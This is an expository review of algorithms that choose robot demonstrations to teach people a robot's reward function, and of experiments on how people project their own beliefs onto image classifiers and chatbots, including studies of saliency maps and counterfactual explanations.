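After the detour alone, the noisy learner wrongly leans towards 5, because the more the robot dislikes mud, the more likely it is to take a detour. The second run corrects this, but the learner still gives the true value a probability of only about one half. Showing both runs again would raise that probability to 0.69. A teacher who assumed this person was an exact learner would have stopped after two runs.

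A learner like the one Shafto and colleagues describe, who knows that someone chose the examples, can infer more from the first run. Suppose the teacher can use only these two maps, picks between them with α = 1, and assumes the viewer is an exact learner. If mud cost 5, showing the robot take the four-step detour would identify the cost, so the teacher would show the two-step detour only a third of the time. If mud cost 3, the teacher would show it half the time. After seeing the two-step detour in the first run, a learner who reasons this way gives a cost of 3 a probability of 0.6, not 0.5. The methods for robot policies assume that the viewer does not consider why the runs were chosen.

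Lee and colleagues describe the second map as having two patches of mud, but the robot's direct route can cross only one of them. If the route crossed both, the robot would lose 6 points, so it would instead take a detour that loses 4.

### One example at a time, or a planned sequence

Huang and colleagues use a greedy algorithm. At each turn, it predicts how each available situation would change the learner's belief, then shows the situation that would give the true reward function the highest probability. It stops after ten examples, or sooner if no other example would raise that probability.

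Greedy choice has a guarantee if the learner starts from a uniform prior and only discards candidates. An example rules out the same candidates whenever it appears, so showing it late can never remove more of them than showing it early. This property, submodularity, means that greedy choice always removes at least 63% as many wrong candidates as the best possible set of the same size. Even with this guarantee, the learner can end up with little confidence in the truth. If the best set would remove all of 100 wrong candidates, the greedy set might leave 36, and the truth would then have a probability of 1 in 37 instead of 1.

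Choosing examples greedily can remove fewer mistaken beliefs than planning ahead. Suppose there are six mistaken beliefs, A to F, and time for two examples. One example removes A, B, C and D, another removes A, B and E, and a third removes C, D and F. The greedy teacher starts with the example that removes four, and can then remove only one more. A teacher who looked ahead would use the other two, which together remove all six.

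Qian and Unhelkar look ahead by treating the lesson itself as a Markov decision process, which they call the Teaching MDP. Its state is the person's belief b, its actions are the examples the teacher can show, and Bayes' rule gives the next state. The teacher's reward after each example is

R = Σ b′(e) K_e

where K_e is the policy knowledge K of someone who holds belief e. This differs from Huang and colleagues' goal, because it gives credit for beliefs that are nearly right. Ana, who overestimates the cost of mud, predicts the robot correctly at nine of the ten junctions. A person torn evenly between the truth and Ana's view would score 0.95 on those junctions by Qian and Unhelkar's measure, and 0.5 by Huang and colleagues'.

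There are too many possible lessons to try them all. In the rescue task, five short runs that may each start from any of 3,200 states make more than 10^17 sequences. AI Teacher samples them with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The root of the tree is the person's estimated belief. Each branch is an example and leads to the belief that Bayes' rule predicts the person will hold after seeing it. The program follows promising branches, adds a new one, simulates the rest of the lesson from there, and uses the result to adjust the scores of all the branches it passed. After many rounds, it shows the most promising example. It groups examples into runs of five consecutive moves to make the lesson easier to follow.

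Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein (in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) also plan ahead, but they score actions differently. They divide the probability of an action under the true reward function by its average probability under the beliefs the person might hold. In the mud example, suppose the person is undecided between costs of 3 and 5, and the noisy choice rule stays the same. Driving through the mud on the second map scores 0.73/0.50, or about 1.5, while another two-step detour scores 0.73/0.84, or about 0.9. The method therefore picks the drive through the mud, which this person would find more surprising.

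### Slicing the space of reward weights

A short list of candidates is convenient, but a person could believe that mud costs 2.4 steps, or 17. Lee and colleagues therefore work with all possible weights at once. A demonstration implies that the robot's route was at least as good as any alternative, which gives an inequality for each alternative:

w · (μ_robot − μ_other) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of reward weights, and each μ counts how often a route meets each feature (with later steps discounted, which the example ignores). On the first map, the robot's route has one patch of mud fewer and two steps more than the direct route, so the inequality becomes −w_mud + 2w_step ≥ 0. If a step has weight −1, the weight of mud is −2 or lower, so the penalty for a patch of mud is at least that of two steps. On the second map, the robot's route has one patch more and four steps fewer than the alternative,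 so w_mud − 4w_step ≥ 0 and the penalty is at most that of four steps. Lee and colleagues (2024) accordingly write in their text that the second run puts an upper bound on the penalty for mud. Their figure caption uses "lowerbounds", which is correct only for the weight, since it is negative and can't be lower than −4.

Each inequality cuts the space of weights in two along a flat boundary and keeps one side, called a half-space. The weights that remain after every cut form the behaviour equivalence class of the demonstrations, which is the set of all reward functions under which those runs would still have been the best. With three features and weights scaled to a length of one, the possible weights cover the surface of a sphere. The smaller the area left after the cuts, the more an exact learner has learned from the demonstrations.

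The cuts can't always single out the true weights. On a grid where the robot moves in four directions, a detour always adds an even number of steps, so a choice about a single patch can never narrow the range of two to four. Maps with more mud can narrow it further. For example, if the robot takes an eight-step detour to avoid three patches, the penalty for each patch must be at least 2⅔ steps. But a learner doesn't need the exact figure if every weight left in the range leads to the same behaviour on all the maps that matter.

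Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, uses these cuts to build the shortest lesson. It collects the inequalities from every possible demonstration, drops those that others already imply, and then repeatedly picks the demonstration that supplies the most remaining inequalities. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expected such lessons to suit an ideal learner better than a person, because a demonstration close to several decision boundaries is informative but hard to interpret. They added easier demonstrations, ordered the lesson from least to most informative, and preferred uncluttered maps that resembled the previous one. Their delivery grid allowed 25,600 demonstrations.

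How much a demonstration teaches also depends on which alternatives the learner compares with the robot's route. The standard method changes one action in the robot's route and then follows the best route from there. Lee and colleagues point out that this can produce alternatives nobody would think of, such as a robot that avoids one patch of mud and then drives through the next. In 2022 they instead used routes that follow from something the person might believe. Their algorithm samples weights from the region the person has not yet ruled out, plans the best route for each, and compares those routes with the robot's. It then shows the demonstration that shrinks the region most. After the person has seen the two-step detour, many of the sampled beliefs give mud such a large penalty that the best route on the second map is a long way round. The robot's direct route contradicts those beliefs,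 so the algorithm ranks that demonstration highly.

### A model that survives contradictory answers

Hard cuts can leave the algorithm with no model of the person once the person starts answering questions. Suppose someone watches the two-step detour and then, on a similar map, predicts that the robot will drive through the mud. The demonstration should have taught them that mud is at least as bad as two extra steps, but their answer implies that they think it is less bad than that. No set of weights satisfies both conditions, so the region is empty. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, examined wrong answers from one of Lee and colleagues' studies and found that, on one test, most of them fitted the belief that mud is less bad than two extra steps.

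Lee and colleagues' 2024 method replaces the region with a particle filter. Each particle is one guess at the weights the person has in mind, with a number for how plausible that guess is. The particles are initially spread over the sphere. Every demonstration and every wrong answer still yields inequalities, but a particle on the wrong side of a cut is not removed. Instead, each particle's plausibility is multiplied by a factor. The factor is the same for all particles on the right side, and on the wrong side it shrinks exponentially with distance from the cut, following a bell-shaped curve adapted to the sphere (the von Mises–Fisher distribution).

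In a simplified version of the filter, three particles stand for mud costs of 1, 3 and 5, and any particle on the wrong side of a cut keeps a fifth of its weight, however far it is from the cut. After the demonstration of the two-step detour, the weights are 0.09, 0.45 and 0.45. The person then predicts that the robot will drive through mud to save two steps, which fits only a cost of 1. The other two particles shrink to a fifth of their weight, so all three have equal weights, as they did at the start. This is reasonable for someone who learned nothing from the demonstration, and the algorithm can choose a new one for them.

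After a few updates, most of the weight may be on a handful of the filter's particles. The algorithm detects this with the effective sample size, 1/Σw², which equals the number of particles when all the weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single particle has all the weight. When the effective sample size drops too low, the algorithm resamples, which moves particles to where the weight is. If hardly any of the particles fit the latest evidence, the algorithm resets the filter. To predict what the person expects on a new map, it draws a few plausible particles that lie far apart, because neighbouring particles tend to predict the same route.

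Resampling also distinguishes the filter from Huang and colleagues' method, which reweights the same candidates throughout the lesson. Reweighting can't help if none of the candidates is close to what the person thinks. AI Teacher is also limited because its planner works as though it could observe the person's belief. Qian and Unhelkar leave to later work a version that asks the person questions to find out what they believe.

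### Tests on simulated learners

Researchers know exactly what a simulated learner believes and how it updates those beliefs. They can therefore check whether an algorithm teaches well when its model of the learner is right, and how much worse it teaches when that model is wrong.

Huang and colleagues built seven simulated passengers, six that followed the relaxed rules described above and one that was exact. They taught each passenger with eight sequences of examples, one designed for each kind of learner and one random. Each passenger inevitably learned best from the sequence designed for it, because the algorithm had optimised the sequence for that passenger. The results from mismatched sequences are more informative about the method. The exact passenger learned the car's weights from any sequence, including the random one, while the other six learned very little from random examples.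 Sequences designed for learners who judge by the physical gap between paths also worked fairly well for the other types, so they are a reasonable choice when the teacher doesn't know which type the learner is.

The sequence for the exact passenger had only one example, and one example can also be enough for mud. Suppose the robot can cross two patches, cross one patch with two extra steps, or cross none with six extra steps. A robot for which mud costs 1 takes the first route, one for which it costs 3 takes the second, and one for which it costs 5 takes the third. An exact learner who sees the robot take the second route can therefore identify the cost. With the same noise as before, seeing that choice raises the noisy learner's probability for the true cost to only 0.52.

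Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested a larger mismatch with two simulated learners. One inferred reward weights and planned with them. The other was an imitator that did not model reward and predicted the action the robot had taken in the most similar situations the learner had seen. Lage and colleagues chose a set of examples for each learner and gave both sets to both learners in three settings: a grid world, a small Pac-Man game and a simulator of HIV treatment.

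When each learner was given examples chosen for it, the imitator predicted more actions correctly in Pac-Man and the HIV simulator, and the reward learner predicted more in the grid world. In most comparisons, a learner did much worse with examples chosen for the other type, but there were two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the reward learner did about as well with the imitator's examples as with its own. In the HIV simulator, the imitator learned a policy from one set of the reward learner's examples that worked nearly as well as the original, even though it predicted few of the original's actions correctly.

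The mud example suggests why a mismatch can do so much harm. A reward learner who has seen both runs knows that the penalty for crossing a patch is equal to between two and four extra steps. If a new map has two patches on the direct route and a four-step detour, this learner expects the robot to take the detour, because the two penalties together exceed four steps. The imitator remembers that the robot last refused a four-step detour and predicts that it will drive through the mud. To correct the imitator, a teacher would have to show that map or a similar one, but an algorithm designed for reward learners would leave such maps out as redundant.

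Qian and Unhelkar compared AI Teacher with three other ways of choosing examples: Huang and colleagues' greedy method, random choice, and a rule that picks the states where the best and worst actions differ most in value. When AI Teacher had the right model of the simulated user, it beat all three on all three tasks. The greedy method was the best of the others. This is the closest the literature comes to testing planning against greedy choice, but the two methods also pursue different goals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning. When the user model was wrong, Qian and Unhelkar describe AI Teacher as "still robust in improving user knowledge", which is a weaker claim than beating the alternatives. The figures for that case are in a supplement.

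Choudhury and colleagues' evidence is even more limited. In a toy grid with three goals, a simulated learner recovered the goals' values better from demonstrations chosen by their method than from ordinary expert behaviour. They had not yet compared the method with other teaching algorithms or tested it with people.

### When the model of the person is wrong

All of these methods take the learner model as given. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, for instance, defines the task as finding the least laborious demonstrations from which a learner will recover an equivalent policy. Like the earlier work it builds on, it assumes that the teacher knows how the learner learns, but the teacher has to guess this when the learner is a person.

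The guess fails if the person's real belief is not among the candidates, because Bayes' rule can only move probability between beliefs already on the list. In 2021, Lee and colleagues made the related objection that Huang and colleagues' method needs the true reward function to be on the list and takes more computation as the list grows. Choudhury and colleagues extend the objection to AI Teacher. Their own method and the particle filter avoid it by drawing beliefs from a continuous range of weights.

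A continuous range of weights doesn't help if the person is thinking about a feature that the model leaves out. Suppose the robot carries a package on the first map and nothing on the second. A viewer might conclude that it avoids mud only to protect its cargo. This belief fits both runs. The algorithm has no feature for cargo, so it would count the viewer as understanding the cost of mud and would end the lesson or move on. A particle filter might detect a problem later, if the viewer's test answers stopped making sense, but it could only adjust the weights for mud and steps. Huang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both assume that the person already knows which features count, but someone who meets the robot in a corridor may not.

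The guess also fails if the person doesn't reason from rewards. Narayan collected 363 written explanations from 25 people who were learning two robots' policies, and sorted the people by the kind of explanation they gave most often. Fifteen wrote mainly about features and their costs, as the model assumes. Two mainly copied earlier demonstrations, four restated the task, three described how confused or confident they felt, and one fitted no category. The fifteen predicted the robots' behavior better than most of the others did.

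Narayan takes this as support for the modelling assumption. It does show that many people think in terms of costs when the instructions have named the features, and that clear-cut imitators were rare. But a person can write that the robot avoids mud because mud is costly without keeping track of every weight that fits the evidence. A large share of people in Lee's thesis got the signs of the weights wrong, which suggests that many do not keep track of them successfully. The right model may also vary with the task. After moving from simulated learners to real ones, Lage and colleagues concluded that people reason about rewards in some settings and imitate in others.

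## Experiments on belief projection with image classifiers

The main experiments on belief projection used image classifiers rather than robots. Predicting a single label takes no planning, so the results don't cover the planning errors people make when predicting what a robot will do.

Psychologists had already found that people project their own beliefs onto each other. People overestimate how many others share their opinions and choices (the false consensus effect), and when predicting someone they know little about, they start from their own beliefs. Yang and colleagues expected people to do the same with an unfamiliar machine. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) later found that people project onto generative AI about as much as they do onto other people.

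### Guessing what the network answered

Yang and colleagues recruited 656 people online and excluded 25 who answered in under a second per picture, leaving 631. They told participants that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. The "robot" was ResNet-50, a widely used neural network for recognising images. Each participant guessed which of two labels the robot had given to each of 150 pictures, and was never told whether the guesses were right.

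The network had mislabelled 100 of the 150 pictures. For these, the two options were the true label and the network's wrong one. For the other 50, they were the true label, which the network had given, and another label that the network often confused with it. Someone who recognised every picture and always projected would therefore predict all of the network's correct answers and none of its errors, for a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 0% and an overall fidelity of 33%. Random guessing would average 50% on all three.

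The 15 conditions differed in what else people saw. The labels were either real names or "Category A" and "Category B". Some people saw four example photographs, two for each label, and others saw none. Some saw saliency maps, which either blurred the unimportant parts of a picture or coloured it by importance. Yang and colleagues left out the combinations with neither real names nor examples, because people could only have guessed. The two styles of map had similar effects, so the analysis combines them.

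### The examples, the maps and the learner model

To choose examples by Bayesian teaching, Yang and colleagues needed a model of the learner. They replaced ResNet-50's last layer with probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), a statistical method that can estimate from just two photographs how likely a new picture is to belong with them. The resulting model, ResNet-50-PLDA, gives the machine's label the probability

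f_L = f(d | τ*) / [f(d | τ*) + f(d | τ)]

Here d is the picture, τ* is the pair of examples for the label the machine chose for it, and τ is the pair for the other label. Each f measures how well the picture fits a pair. Yang and colleagues called a set of four examples helpful if f_L was above 0.8, meaning the picture fit τ* more than four times as well as τ.

ResNet-50-PLDA also produced the answers that participants had to predict, so the learner model and the machine shared the same parameters. In effect, the teacher assumed a learner who already processed pictures the same way as the machine and only needed reminding of the two categories. Yang and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that the network learned from human labels. They also found that people and the network tended to have trouble with the same categories. But a person who can see that a picture shows a barn has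 a reason to resist predicting "flagpole", and the learner model has no such reason.

The saliency maps came from a simpler procedure. A program covered each picture with 1,000 random masks, one at a time, and recorded the score the network gave the label in question each time. It then averaged the masks, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The parts of the picture that show through the averaged mask are those that most affected the network's answer.

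### What the explanations changed

The main comparison is between 76 people who saw only the picture and the two named labels, and 66 who also saw helpful examples and maps. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the group means, and Yang and colleagues did not make these calculations.

| | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (machine's correct answers predicted) | 85.3% | 78.9% |
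| Specificity (machine's errors predicted) | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall fidelity in the experiment | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Overall fidelity if the machine erred on 10% of pictures (calculated) | 80.0% | 75.4% |
| Discrimination, d′ (calculated) | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Without explanations, people's predictions were much closer to the projecting pattern than to accurate prediction. They correctly predicted 32.5% of the machine's errors, but they may not have recognized them as errors. Someone who mistakes a silky terrier for a Yorkshire terrier and assumes that the machine agrees will predict correctly if the machine made the same mistake.

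The full explanation raised specificity by 11.4 percentage points and lowered sensitivity by 6.4. Overall fidelity rose because two thirds of the pictures were errors. It would also rise at any other error rate q for which

11.4q > 6.4(1 − q)

which works out at an error rate above about 36%. Below that, the explanations would make people's predictions worse overall, assuming that sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. With a machine that erred on 10% of pictures, fidelity would fall by 4.6 points, and someone who ignored the explanations and always expected the right answer would beat both groups with 90%.

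The 36% threshold is only a rough estimate, because sensitivity in the explained group has a wide confidence interval, from 71.6% to 84.8%. If the other means are held fixed, the threshold would be 54% at the lower end of that interval and about 4% at the upper end. The threshold also weights all wrong predictions equally. With an error rate of 10%, the explanations would still be worth having if missing an error did more than five times as much harm as wrongly expecting one. Missed errors could easily be that much more harmful in a medical system, but perhaps not in an app that sorts holiday photographs.

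### Better discrimination or more suspicion

People can catch more errors either by getting better at telling errors from correct answers or by expecting errors more often. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each picture gives a person some degree of suspicion that the machine got it wrong, and that the person predicts an error when the suspicion passes a threshold. The measure d′ is the gap between the average suspicion on errors and on correct answers, in standard deviations:

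d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell errors from correct answers at all.

Calculated from the group means, d′ was 0.60 without explanations and 0.65 with them. At a neutral threshold, that increase would raise the share of correct predictions from about 62% to about 63%, both for errors and for correct answers. The threshold moved much more, with people predicting an error on about 27% of pictures without explanations and 36% with them. If the explanations had only lowered the threshold, the observed fall in sensitivity would have come with a specificity of about 42%. Greater suspicion can therefore account for roughly nine of the eleven points gained in specificity.

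This calculation may underestimate d′ for the explained group. Averaging over people with different thresholds tends to make d′ look smaller than it is for a typical individual, and people in that group differed more from each other. Fitting the model to each participant's answers would give a fairer estimate. Still, there is little evidence in the group means that people became much better at knowing when the machine would be wrong.

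### The evidence from familiarity

Yang and colleagues argue that the explanations worked by reducing projection, and their best evidence concerns familiar categories. To measure familiarity, they asked seven raters whether they could match the labels to the pictures for each pair of categories. People who project should expect the machine to be right about pictures they find easy themselves, and participants did. The odds of predicting a correct answer were three times as high for pairs that all seven raters found familiar as for pairs that none did, and the odds of predicting an error were about 60% lower.

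The saliency maps weakened both tendencies. A uniform rise in suspicion wouldn't do this, because familiarity would still have the same influence. The maps seem to have had the most effect where people were surest of their own answer, which is what we would expect if the maps reduced projection. A map that highlighted the weathervane and little of the building could make someone doubt that the network had answered "barn".

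The maps reduced belief projection but did not help people predict when the classifier would disagree with them. On familiar pictures, the maps made people more likely to expect disagreement, whether the classifier was wrong or right. Across all the conditions, maps multiplied the odds of predicting an error by about 1.5 and the odds of predicting a correct answer by about 0.57. The second effect slightly outweighs the first, so the maps did not improve people's overall ability to tell errors from correct answers.

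The comparison of helpful with random examples gives better evidence of learning. Helpful examples roughly doubled the odds that people predicted a correct answer, without reducing their prediction of errors. Suspicion alone can't explain that result. In a separate study, people slightly preferred helpful examples to random ones and clearly preferred them to misleading ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that examples and maps complement each other, because examples help people recognise correct answers, especially in unfamiliar categories such as breeds of terrier, and maps help them spot errors in familiar categories.

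However, Yang and colleagues spread the "random" sets evenly over the whole range of f_L, from 0 to 1, rather than simply drawing photographs at random. About half of these sets would therefore have led the learner model to the wrong label, so much of the advantage of helpful examples over random ones may come from the harm done by misleading ones. Compared with no examples, the helpful and random sets together had no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity.

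In this comparison, the learner model's probabilities predicted how well people did when the machine was right, so the model did capture something about people. The probabilities did not significantly predict how well people did when the machine was wrong (p = 0.89). The method for choosing examples therefore had no detectable effect on the cases where projection misleads people.

### A second test, with harder pictures

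Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, tested the same kinds of explanation on 160 new people. Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that people find easy but that a classifier gets confidently wrong. The participants were divided equally between no explanation, maps, examples, and both, and all the examples were of the helpful kind. Converting the published regression coefficients into percentages, for a typical participant and category, gives these rates of correct prediction:

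| | Ordinary image, machine right | Ordinary image, machine wrong | Adversarial image, machine wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| Maps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| Examples | 88% | 32% | 35% |
| Both | 88% | 39% | 47% |

The maps made participants much better at predicting the classifier's errors and only slightly worse at predicting its correct answers. They helped most with adversarial images, presumably because the network tends to use strange features in those cases.

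The examples were supposed to confirm the machine's correct answers, but people who saw them predicted fewer of its correct answers than people who saw nothing, and only slightly more of its errors. Adding examples to maps also gave worse results than maps alone. This counts against the conclusion that examples and maps complement each other, at least for categories that people already know. It doesn't contradict the earlier data, in which helpful examples worked better than a mixture that included misleading ones.

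### Comparing the machine's map with one's own

Neither experiment explains why only some maps change a person's mind. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people compare the machine's map with the one they would have drawn themselves. Suppose a picture shows a toaster, and the machine might have answered "toaster" or "quill". If the highlighted area looks like what a person would circle to justify "quill", that person becomes more inclined to think the machine answered "quill".

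The theory is an application of Bayes' rule. The probability that a person gives to label c, after seeing picture x and map e, is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

where the sum runs over both labels. The prior, P(c | x), is what people expect without a map, and this is where projection enters. The likelihood depends on how similar the machine's map is to the person's own map for that label, e_P:

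p(e | c, x) = λ exp(−λ[1 − sim(e, e_P)])

The similarity is 1 if the two maps highlight the same places in the same proportions, and 0 if they don't overlap. The constant λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less similar, and it is the only number that has to be fitted to people's predictions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a map 80% of people would expect "toaster" and 20% would expect "quill". The machine's map has a similarity of 0.4 to the map people would draw for "toaster" and 0.8 to the one for "quill", and λ is 5. The map is then e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely under "quill", which raises the probability of "quill" from 20% to about 65%. If the two similarities had been equal, the map would not have changed these probabilities, however clear it looked.

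The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who proposed in 1987 that people generalize less readily from one thing to another as the two seem less alike. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) supports this law for photographs with 605,019 human judgements. Applying the law to saliency maps requires the further assumption that people judge them in the same way.

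### Testing the theory

The test used 89 pictures, of which ResNet-50 had misclassified 59. To supply the prior, 41 people predicted its answers without maps. Another 46 predicted them with maps. Two further groups drew the maps that people would expect by circling the parts of each picture that mattered for a label. After exclusions, 65 people had drawn maps for the true labels and 72 for the alternatives.

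Without maps, people expected the classifier to give the true label 73% of the time. With maps, they predicted 47% of its errors, up from 33%, and 83% of its correct answers, down from 86%. The same two calculations as before give better results for the explanations here. Maps would improve overall fidelity at any error rate above about 18%, and d′ rises from about 0.64 to 0.88. Maps can therefore improve discrimination, though the size of the gain seems to depend on the pictures and on what else people see. Maps made predictions worse for 33 of the 89 pictures.

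*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* reports a rank correlation of 0.86 between the theory's predictions and people's actual fidelity across the 89 pictures. The theory also reproduced the large gain on errors and the small loss on correct answers, without information about which answers were errors. It can do this because a network sometimes gives the right answer after attending to an odd part of the picture. People then see a map they would not have drawn and wrongly expect a mistake.

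The correlation makes the theory look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the prior alone already contains a lot of information. People without maps did far better on some pictures than on others, and most of those differences would remain whatever the maps showed. Comparisons with reduced versions of the theory are a better test. The full version predicted held-out pictures significantly better than the prior alone, and better than versions with a cruder measure of similarity or a curve that broke Shepard's law. Mean squared error fell by 0.014, 0.005 and 0.015 respectively. The researchers had registered these tests in advance. They later relaxed their rule for excluding careless drawings, which would have removed 82% of one group, but the results also held under the original rule.

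One group of people drew the maps and another made the predictions, and the theory uses the average drawing. The experiment therefore supports the theory as an account of what groups conclude from a map, but it can't show that any individual imagines a map of their own and compares it with the one they are shown. Applying the theory also takes a lot of work, because someone has to collect human drawings for every new picture.

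### When saliency maps fail to help

Other laboratories have had mixed results with saliency maps. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies, including those Yang's group had done by then. Of the 47 that compared maps with no explanation, 55% found that maps helped on at least one measure, 30% that they hurt on at least one, and 70% that they had no effect on at least one. No study found a consistent benefit when people had to predict the machine's answer. When maps did help in tasks about the machine, they usually helped only with its errors, as in the experiments by Yang's group.

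The exceptions fit the 2022 theory quite well. Colin and colleagues (2022) found that maps helped people detect a biased classifier, but not predict which of two similar species of fox a classifier would choose. Müller suggests the maps failed in such cases because they looked almost the same whether the classifier was right or wrong. According to the theory, a map gives people no reason to change their minds if it resembles what they would draw for both labels, which can happen here because the fox is in the same place whichever species the classifier chooses.

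Maps are most reliably useful for showing that a classifier relies on something it shouldn't. Even then, people have to know what a good map looks like, and their standards may be wrong. *When more precision is worse* (2026) cites evidence that people want a classifier to represent a scene as precisely as possible, without realising that this can make it less robust in other scenes. A map that closely matches a person's own drawing can therefore lead them to trust the classifier more than they should.

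### Radiologists and a collapsed lung

In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested Bayesian teaching on X-rays, which fewer people can interpret than everyday images. The participants were seven radiology residents and one medical student, and the classifier was a neural network that detects pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Each participant first diagnosed an X-ray, then studied four examples of the network's correct and incorrect diagnoses of both healthy and diseased lungs. They then saw the network's saliency map for the original X-ray and predicted the network's diagnosis.

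On average, the participants correctly predicted 6 of the network's 8 diagnoses, with a range from 5 to 7. The network was wrong on half of the X-rays, so a perfect diagnostician who always projected would have scored 4. The participants' predictions also followed the network's answers after the analysis controlled for their own diagnoses, so they were evidently doing more than projecting.

It is less clear that the examples taught them anything, because everyone in this part of the study saw explanations and there was no comparison group. The saliency map was also unusually revealing. It showed the probability of pneumothorax that the network had computed for each point of the X-ray, and the network based its diagnosis on those probabilities. A participant who saw a large bright patch could guess that the network had answered "present" without understanding why the patch was there.

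In the second part, participants saw the network's diagnosis and decided whether they would certify the network for similar X-rays. They certified it in 46 of 64 cases when the diagnosis was right and 25 of 64 when it was wrong. Folke and colleagues call this appropriate trust. But the decisions depended mostly on whether the participant agreed with the diagnosis, and adding examples to the maps made no reliable difference. In 16 of the 25 cases where participants certified the network after a wrong diagnosis, one reason they gave was that the diagnosis was correct. Doctors can check whether they agree with a diagnosis without any explanation, and this check fails whenever they make the same mistake as the network.

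Some written comments show participants making better use of the explanations. They objected that the network had relied on the wrong part of the image, or had done badly on lungs with earlier surgery, and refused to certify it for similar cases even though it had classified the current one correctly. The study is too small to show how common such reasoning would be.

### Explanations that change beliefs about the world

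An explanation can also cause the reverse of projection, in which people assume that a pattern the machine uses is also true of the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022) studied this in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, using counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the machine's answer.

Participants read about a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An AI system had predicted that he earned less than £30,000. One group also read explanations, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse. This may be true of the system, because people who rent penthouses tend to earn more, but renting one wouldn't necessarily raise Tom's salary.

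Participants considered nine factors, including a degree, an office plant and expensive haircuts. For each one, they rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with that factor to earn more. They also rated how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. Tešić and Hahn used the recommendation ratings to measure belief in a causal link.

In the first experiment, with 93 people, those who read the explanations recommended the factors more strongly than those who saw only the prediction or no AI system. But they did not rate the factors as better predictors of salary than the prediction-only group did. The explanations apparently changed people's beliefs about what causes a higher salary, rather than about what correlates with one. The effect was small overall and did not appear for education or for working in the public or private sector, which people already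 regarded as causes.

The second experiment repeated the result with 271 people and tested a remedy. Half of the participants read a note that AI systems learn correlations and that a factor linked with higher salary need not cause it. Those in this half who saw explanations also read that the explanations described correlations. The note lowered their recommendations to about the level of those who had seen only the prediction.

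A recommendation is an indirect measure of belief. Some participants may have taken the explanations as hints about what the experimenters wanted them to recommend, and the note as a hint to stop. Tešić and Hahn also invented the system and its explanations, which all had the same simple form with a single factor. Even so, the result shows a gap in tests in which people only predict a machine's output, because someone could learn from these explanations exactly what the system would say about Tom and still give him bad advice.

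## What people assume about language models and robots

When a picture has a correct label, such as "barn", someone who expects a classifier to give that label may be projecting their own answer or may simply expect the classifier to be accurate. Yang and colleagues' experiment could not fully separate these two explanations. Questions of taste separate them better, because sensible people answer such questions differently. If generous people expect a machine to be generous and selfish people expect it to be selfish, the machine's competence can't explain the difference.

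### Predicting a chatbot's choices

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* reports an experiment of this kind from January 2025. Three hundred people in the United States made nine decisions for small sums of real money. They chose, for example, how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, how many to bet on a gamble, and how much extra money they would want in return for waiting another month for a payment. They then predicted what an AI chatbot chose on average when told to decide for a busy user, and earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of the actual average. The chatbot was OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, but participants did not know this. They received no feedback until the end.

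The experiment was designed to detect two errors. Anthropomorphic projection means expecting the AI to choose like the average person, and self-projection means expecting it to choose like oneself. A single formula covers both:

predicted action = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × bias

The bias is the AI's actual choice minus the average human choice. Someone who understands the AI perfectly is not influenced by their own choice (ρ = 0) and allows for the whole bias (r = 1). Self-projection raises ρ, and anthropomorphic projection lowers r.

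Suppose people give away 30 tokens on average and the AI gives 50, so the bias is 20. Let ρ be 0.4 and r be 0.15, both typical measured values. Cara, who would give 10 tokens, predicts that the AI will give 4 + 18 + 3 = 25. Dev, who would give 60, predicts 24 + 18 + 3 = 45. Dev's prediction is closer only because Dev happens to be about as generous as the AI. Across the group, differences in people's own choices cancel out, and the average prediction is 33 whatever the value of ρ. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the group's average prediction, and ρ from how predictions vary with people's own choices.

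In the real version of this game, people gave 27 tokens on average and GPT-4o gave 49, but the average prediction was 32. Across the nine problems, the published estimates of r run from 0.08 to 0.20. The estimate for one problem, a gamble with a 35% chance of tripling the stake, is misleading. People bet 32 tokens and GPT-4o bet 12, yet people predicted that it would bet 36. They expected it to bet more than people do, but it bet less, so the formula would make r about −0.2. The published figure is +0.15 because the researchers' measure compares distances and ignores direction.

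Estimates of ρ were between 0.35 and 0.49 in the eight problems with numerical answers. In the 100-token game, for example, participants tended to predict that the AI would give about 3.5 more tokens for every 10 more they gave themselves. In the ninth problem, a prisoner's dilemma with only two options, people who cooperated put the AI's chance of cooperating about 15 percentage points higher than people who did not.

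To check whether participants were just repeating their earlier answers from memory, the researchers asked them to predict what the AI would do in a game they had not played themselves, with 200 tokens to share. People who had given more in the similar games expected the AI to give more in this one, while their willingness to gamble explained very little of their predictions. People seem to project a general trait, such as generosity, and not just particular answers.

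Some of this may be reasonable. The formula includes the average human choice, which people didn't know. Someone unsure of it could sensibly treat their own choice as a clue to what other people would do, and so to what a chatbot trained on other people's writing would do.

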